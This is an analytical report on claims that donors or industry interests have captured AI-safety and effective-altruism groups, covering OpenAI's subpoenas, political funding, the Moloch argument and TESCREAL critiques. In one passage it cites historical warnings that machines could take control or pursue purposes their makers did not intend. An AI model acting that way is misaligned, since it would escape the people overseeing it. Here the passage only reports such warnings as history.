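OpenAI suspected that Musk, or Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta, was behind its critics. It wanted all their communications mentioning Musk, Zuckerberg or Meta, and information about their donors. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI had also demanded everything he had exchanged with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder. He said he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk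 funded him.

One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had worked on a California AI safety law. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas is normal.

This search has not publicly produced any document showing that Musk or Meta paid for the criticism. OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise one before its 2026 trial against Musk. Gizmodo, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reported that the documents OpenAI wanted from Calvin don't exist.

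The search is limited evidence, though. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for, and a judge who had allowed part of the company's inquiry said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope" of it. OpenAI was also looking mainly for links to Musk and Meta, so it could easily have missed instructions from Moskovitz or Tallinn, whose support for such groups was already public. The result is strong evidence against OpenAI's theory but only weak evidence against Sacks's.

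The subpoenas did their recipients some harm. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, Johnston applied for insurance against legal costs and every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech".

About a year later, OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode had helped to organise. OpenAI's leaders probably would not have done so if they had believed at the time that Encode was part of a hidden campaign against the company.

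### The accusers' own campaigns

Sacks has interests of his own. George Packer reported in a profile for *The Atlantic* that ethics experts and members of Congress objected to Sacks's stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies while he oversaw AI policy. Sacks left that post in March 2026 but still helps lead the president's council of science advisers. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as surprisingly durable.

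A financial motive doesn't prove that Sacks is wrong or insincere, and Moskovitz's former shares in Anthropic didn't prove that about him either. Anyone who thinks such a motive disqualifies one of them should think it disqualifies the other too.

The *Stanford Review*'s method of inferring coordination from links between people could also be applied to the newspaper itself. Peter Thiel co-founded it in 1987, and Sacks worked on it as a student before joining him at PayPal. Thiel also donated to Yudkowsky's institute and gave a keynote speech at the first EA Summit. Nothing suggests that Sacks's friends or an early patron of AI safety arranged the investigation, but someone could use these links to claim either.

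The administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 was coordinated. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) notes that Trump's officials, who rarely agree about AI, suddenly agreed about this. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and a senior Pentagon official called their ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A memo was circulating in the White House within days.

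The similar wording, close timing and private memo are more evidence of coordination than Wang found. They still don't show wrongdoing, because officials in the same government are supposed to agree on a message. Nolan and Forlini see a political purpose in the attacks, because opponents of regulation could discredit it by turning AI risk into a culture war before Congress passed any laws. The administration also feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market. The campaign doesn't seem to have worked, as hostility to AI has grown since it began.

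Both sides also have political funding. The industry's main political committee, Leading the Future, had about $100 million for campaigns in 2025. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which funds committees such as the one Adler supported. Anthropic announced its donation on its website.

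American law makes this kind of money hard to trace. A political committee must report its donors, but an advocacy non-profit usually doesn't have to. When the non-profit gives to the committee, voters see the non-profit's name but may never learn who paid it. Both sides use this arrangement. OpenAI also has senior people on both sides, since its president helps pay for the campaign against AI regulation and its chief scientist signed the letter.

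The best evidence of hidden payments in this dispute is about the industry's side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of being paid for, but one was identified as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a non-profit connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The group's director had told the *New York Post* that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting fear of AI.

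Model Republic infers most of the payments from patterns in the posts, so some influencers may have posted without pay because they liked the articles. It also has an obvious interest, because it belongs to The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed. It has less reason to scrutinize the videos that ControlAI paid for.

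## Could the same pattern have arisen without anyone planning it?

Donors, researchers and company founders in these movements agree about a great deal, and critics often take this as a sign of a plan. But good arguments could have convinced them separately, or money and friendship could have pushed them in the same direction without anyone intending it. Rich people could have chosen a philosophy that already suited them, or they all could have absorbed the same ideas about the future long before they met. Each of these explanations predicts something that deliberate capture does not.

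### People changed their minds

If arguments and evidence persuaded people, some who never dealt with the donors should have reached the same conclusion. Opinions should also change when the technology changes, regardless of what happens to the grants.

People were warning about AI decades before Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried put money into AI safety, and before any of them was born. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it rather than the one they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell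 them how to control it.

A donor's control over grantees can't easily explain why leading AI scientists and much of the public worry about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, began warning the public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and said he had previously thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away. Neither man needed a grant to find work or an audience. In the *Politico* poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, and presumably most of them have had no contact with grantmakers.

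Even so, the donors had some effect. The Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, organised the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton and Bengio both signed in 2023. Hinton and Bengio believed what they signed, but many people heard about it because a funded group had collected the signatures. Bengio later started a laboratory with support from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, though he had already spoken out by then.

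People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. So even if the danger is real, donors could have a large effect on whether people study alignment or campaign for stricter laws, while having little effect on whether they fear AI.

Defenders also point to the movement's popularity. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026) describes tens of thousands of people who share a simple question, and cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with EA's principles support it. Such support is weak evidence that EA's arguments persuaded people, because people who like a movement are more likely to learn about it.

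A harder test is whether people change their minds when their reasons stop applying. Effective altruists say they look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable (more work would help). Jacobin argues that AI safety is now neither neglected, since investors have valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, nor tractable, since nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. If effective altruists kept funding it, it would seem less likely that they were following an argument.

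Jacobin's argument about neglect is weak, because investors are paying for Anthropic's future sales, and an industry can be rich while few people work on the damage it might do. Jacobin's argument about tractability is better. Coefficient is rapidly increasing its spending on AI safety, so it should be able to explain what results would persuade it to spend less.

Jacobin also overstates how far the money has moved. It uses a public database to count about $150 million in global health grants from Coefficient in 2025, while the shares in Moore's survey imply about $350 million.

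### Shared money and shared friends

Jacobin's main complaint is that EA has become "a playground and safety net" for a small group around the tech industry. It cites Manifund's decision, despite considerable uproar, to hire Caroline Ellison, the former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, who had pleaded guilty to fraud. A group can help its members in this way without anyone deciding what they should believe.

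In 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a member of the EA Forum described how such a group might end up protecting an AI company by accident. The writer compared this to Moloch, the name Scott Alexander had used for situations in which people compete sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. The process has five steps:

1. Effective altruists compared causes and ranked AI safety near the top.
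2. Some of them therefore went to work at AI companies.
3. A few of those companies, above all Anthropic, became enormously valuable and made their staff rich.
4. The staff give money away through the funds and advisers that effective altruists have built.
5. Some of that money goes to the groups that test and criticise the companies.

The pattern could arise without any donor threatening anyone. The writer expects Anthropic's employees to prefer to fund groups whose work is compatible with the company continuing to operate, such as those that design voluntary safety tests. Groups that want it to stop, such as PauseAI, will probably get little. The employees may also drift towards their employer's idea of safety, and experience the change as learning, because their colleagues, their friends and the charities they support all share that idea.

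Results are much harder to measure in AI safety than in global health, so people are less likely to correct a shared mistake. Donors therefore rely on experts, many of whom work at AI companies or at charities that the same community funds.

A reader pointed out that the selection starts even earlier, when Anthropic hires people who already believe in its approach, and the writer agreed. If that is right, the employees may have changed their minds very little, and we couldn't judge how persuasive the company is from a survey that found they all agreed with it.

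Deliberate capture requires someone to intervene, but the forum writer explains the pattern through ordinary choices alone. If that explanation is right, safety groups would go easy on Anthropic without being told to, and would keep doing so even if the largest donor left.

The writer defines capture broadly, counting a group as captured once its funding weakens its ability to publish findings that would hurt the funder, even if it has never had such findings. The writer compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest. This describes a conflict of interest well. But by this report's definition, the river groups became captured only when they stopped sampling near the brewery, not when they accepted the brewer's first cheque.

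The writer admits that several things could weaken the effect:

- Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union increasingly pay for their own work on AI safety.
- Foundations outside EA, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund the subject.
- Anthropic employs thousands of people, and some may fund its critics, just as drug-company employees sometimes support critics of their industry.
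- EA's funders may already have good rules on conflicts of interest. The writer didn't know what rules they had.

Unusually for this debate, the writer also predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40 percent of the funding for AI-safety non-profits. The writer expected groups that call for binding limits on AI companies to grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds a lot of money from governments or others outside the industry. The writer would admit being wrong if more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

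The prediction about Anthropic's share could easily come true. If other funders together give $1.85 billion a year, which is Manifund's forecast for the whole field in 2026, Anthropic money would need to reach about $1.23 billion a year to make up 40 percent of the new $3.08 billion total. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly $66 billion that employees' pledges and the company's match were worth at the offering price. A 40 percent share would show that the field depends on Anthropic money, but it wouldn't show capture, because generous employees with no influence over anyone would produce the same figure.

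The funding thresholds also overlap. If 45 percent of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55 percent from outside the industry, that would both fulfil the writer's prediction and meet the funding half of the writer's condition for being wrong.

The prediction about groups that want binding limits is more useful, but even if it holds, Anthropic's employees may simply think those groups' proposals are bad. To check, one could compare the employees with donors who hold similar opinions about AI but own no Anthropic shares. If the employees were much less willing to fund calls for binding limits, their financial interest would be a more likely cause.

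### Ideas that suit the rich

If donors already like a movement's message, they can fund that movement instead of another one, without needing to change it.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 new groups want to end poverty. Half want to tax large fortunes, and half want the owners of those fortunes to give money away. Rich donors fund 2 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second. If the groups without funding close, one group that favours taxes and ten that favour giving survive. Anyone who arrives later will find that 91 percent of the groups do not object to large fortunes, although nobody in them has changed their mind.

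Soon after FTX collapsed, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein argued in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that EA "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture by the rich". Donors can always withhold their money, and philanthropy has few safeguards against the power this gives them. EA was supposed to be one, since donors who accept its standards can't fund just anything. Táíwò and Stein think it instead gave donors a respectable way to fund what already excited them, and that longtermism, whatever its merits as philosophy, lets technology billionaires present a "pet project" as rigorous concern for humanity.

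They also blame the movement's own choices. MacAskill recruited at MIT and encouraged people to earn to give in order to find future donors, which made strategic sense. They argue that this also kept the movement's politics close to rich people's interests.

Their main figures are less convincing. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to work on risks from AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, although malaria had killed some 627,000 people the year before. But here they are comparing a whole cause with a single charity, and by their own account AI was only Open Philanthropy's second-largest cause.

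Gyauch-Lewis claims in *The New Republic* that the donors wanted to hoard wealth and build an oligarchy, and needed a philosophy to justify it. Bunk's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* makes a similar case, calling EA a conservative movement that presents billionaires as the solution to global poverty rather than its cause.

These arguments explain why a billionaire might like EA more than socialism, but they don't explain as well why one would choose it over doing nothing. EA asks its followers to give away a great deal, and a billionaire who only wanted an excuse for being rich could say that the market had rewarded talent. But praising a philosophy doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, as when Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

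Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, points out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. If donors could give carefully long before EA, critics can reasonably ask what else attracted them to it. One answer is a shared way of thinking. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes newly rich people in Silicon Valley who were eager to use the strategies that had worked for them in business. Someone who made a fortune from a few risky investments may find it natural to fund charities that will probably fail but could do enormous good, whether or not this serves their own interests.

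Rich people don't always fund what suits them. In *The billionaires funding degrowth*, Yglesias (2026) points out that Jeff Bezos's climate fund gave $100 million to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposes a bill meant to make building easier. Bezos, however, has publicly blamed overregulation for expensive housing. Yglesias suspects that some donors want the prestige of a famous charity and don't look closely at its politics. The grant wasn't for fighting the bill, so it shows carelessness at most.

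Yglesias also doubts that money explains most advocates' opinions, because people who work in politics usually decide what they want to do and then look for a funder, and on most subjects they could find one on either side. This is a good general warning, but it applies less well to AI safety, where one organisation supplied most of the philanthropic money in 2025, and where Moskovitz had paid enough attention to his grants to stop funding several subjects himself.

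If affinity explains the pattern, the donors' favourite ideas should predate their funding, and the funding should have spread those ideas without changing them. If the donors deliberately captured the movements, the ideas should have changed to suit the donors. Yudkowsky's institute was already concerned about AI when Thiel began to support it, which fits affinity better.

### A shared vision of the future

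Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that donors, company founders and safety researchers share an ideology. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they call it the TESCREAL bundle. The name is an acronym for seven sets of ideas:

| Letter | Name | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to give themselves new abilities and much longer lives |
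| E | Extropianism | An early transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s, that believed in perpetual progress |
| S | Singularitarianism | Technology will soon advance faster than people can understand, perhaps because AI improves itself |
| C | Cosmism | People will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, as the community around LessWrong tries to do |
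| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres asked why companies are trying to build AGI at all. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, gives their answer that much of the motivation goes back to eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how they reached it. They read the writings of leading figures, reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that the seven sets of ideas in the bundle had common roots and many of the same followers, promised either paradise or doom, shared a preoccupation with intelligence that led to discriminatory views, and had very rich supporters. The supporters they name are Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin,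 Bankman-Fried and Andreessen.

They also argue that talk of safety helps companies avoid blame, because a company that says it is protecting humanity from a future catastrophe can distract from the harm its products do now. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) builds on this argument, arguing that the movement's focus on catastrophes has shaped the safety policies that AI companies publish, and that the "humanity" the movement promises to save leaves out Black people.

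Torres gave a fuller explanation in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both expect technology to produce a splendid future in space, but disagree about whether AI will get humanity there or kill everyone first. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thinks profit is only part of the explanation.

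Some of the history supports this. Yudkowsky's institute originally wanted to speed AI up. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nick Bostrom once sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list. He later apologised for using a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw his claim about race and intelligence. This is evidence about Bostrom, but not about the views of someone who joined EA to buy bed nets.

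The usual reply is that the TESCREAL label groups together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, makes this case by comparing Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI would cause deaths. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* criticizes both effective altruism and accelerationism, and it also treats them as competing ideologies, though it notes that effective altruists still push for AI.

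Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that most people don't, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. A medieval peasant visiting modern America would be right to think it important that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but wrong to conclude that the two parties want the same laws. Brennan thinks Torres often makes this kind of mistake. An effective altruist can be convinced that AI is dangerous without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

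Torres also uses the label inconsistently. The Truthdig article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its parts. Under the looser definition, every effective altruist who accepts longtermism qualifies, even though longtermism grew out of EA. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the bundle more cautiously, as "distinct but overlapping communities".

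Shared assumptions could explain why the donors and the researchers they fund agree without instructions. They could also explain why people on both sides of the fight over regulation describe AI as the most important technology in history. Donors' control of safety groups could not explain that. But shared assumptions can't explain why Moskovitz pays for AI safety while Andreessen pays for a campaign against AI regulation, because that depends on what the two men disagree about.

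Shared beliefs don't rule out a plan either. A donor who hopes humanity will settle space could have a motive to capture a movement, though a motive alone doesn't prove that the donor did so.

### Is unplanned capture less serious?

If nobody planned the pattern, the accusation against any one person is less serious, since someone who meant no harm usually deserves less blame than a schemer. The pattern may still be just as bad for everyone else. If a safety group fails to report a dangerous AI model, the public faces the same danger whether a donor ordered the silence or the staff kept quiet to please a funder.

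People who plan a capture are dangerous because they can find new ways to get the result they want when someone blocks the old ones, but they can also be exposed, dismissed or sued. If nobody planned it, there is no culprit to remove. The people involved may sincerely deny that it is happening, and their replacements would face the same incentives. But unlike planners, most of the people involved would probably be glad to fix the problem if they noticed it.

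The distinction between accident and intent also fades over time. One reader of the Moloch essay argued that incentives hadn't trapped Anthropic, that the company was choosing to make things worse, and that nobody should let it blame its circumstances. The writer replied that the essay was about charities that depend on the company's employees, and that the danger to them was the same either way. Both have a point, but donors and charities that have read such warnings can't keep calling the result an accident, and if they keep an arrangement because it protects them, they come close to intending it.

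Looking for a secret order, or removing the person who gave it, works only against a plan. Other remedies would help in both cases:

| Remedy | How it would hinder a planner | How it would help if there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Long grants that donors can't take back | A donor can't threaten to stop paying next year | Staff have less reason to guess what the donor wants to hear |
| A budget for critics, which the donors' advisers don't control | A donor can't starve opponents of money | People with unusual views can afford to stay in the field |
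| Publishing the original source of each large grant | Hidden payments become riskier | Readers can see when several groups depend on the same fortune |
| Evaluators with public funding | A company's friends can't cut off every test of its products | Some testers have no hope of a gift from its employees |

None of these is a complete answer. Long grants also protect bad work, for instance, and governments have interests of their own in AI.

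Táíwò and Stein favour a bigger change, "participatory funding", in which the people a charity affects help control it. This is easiest to imagine for a charity that works in particular villages, whose residents could say whether they prefer bed nets or cash. It is harder to imagine for AI safety, which affects everyone alive and, longtermists would add, people who don't exist yet. A panel of citizens chosen by lot, like a jury, could decide how to spend part of a donor's budget. The panel would still need experts to explain the choices, and the donor shouldn't pick those experts.
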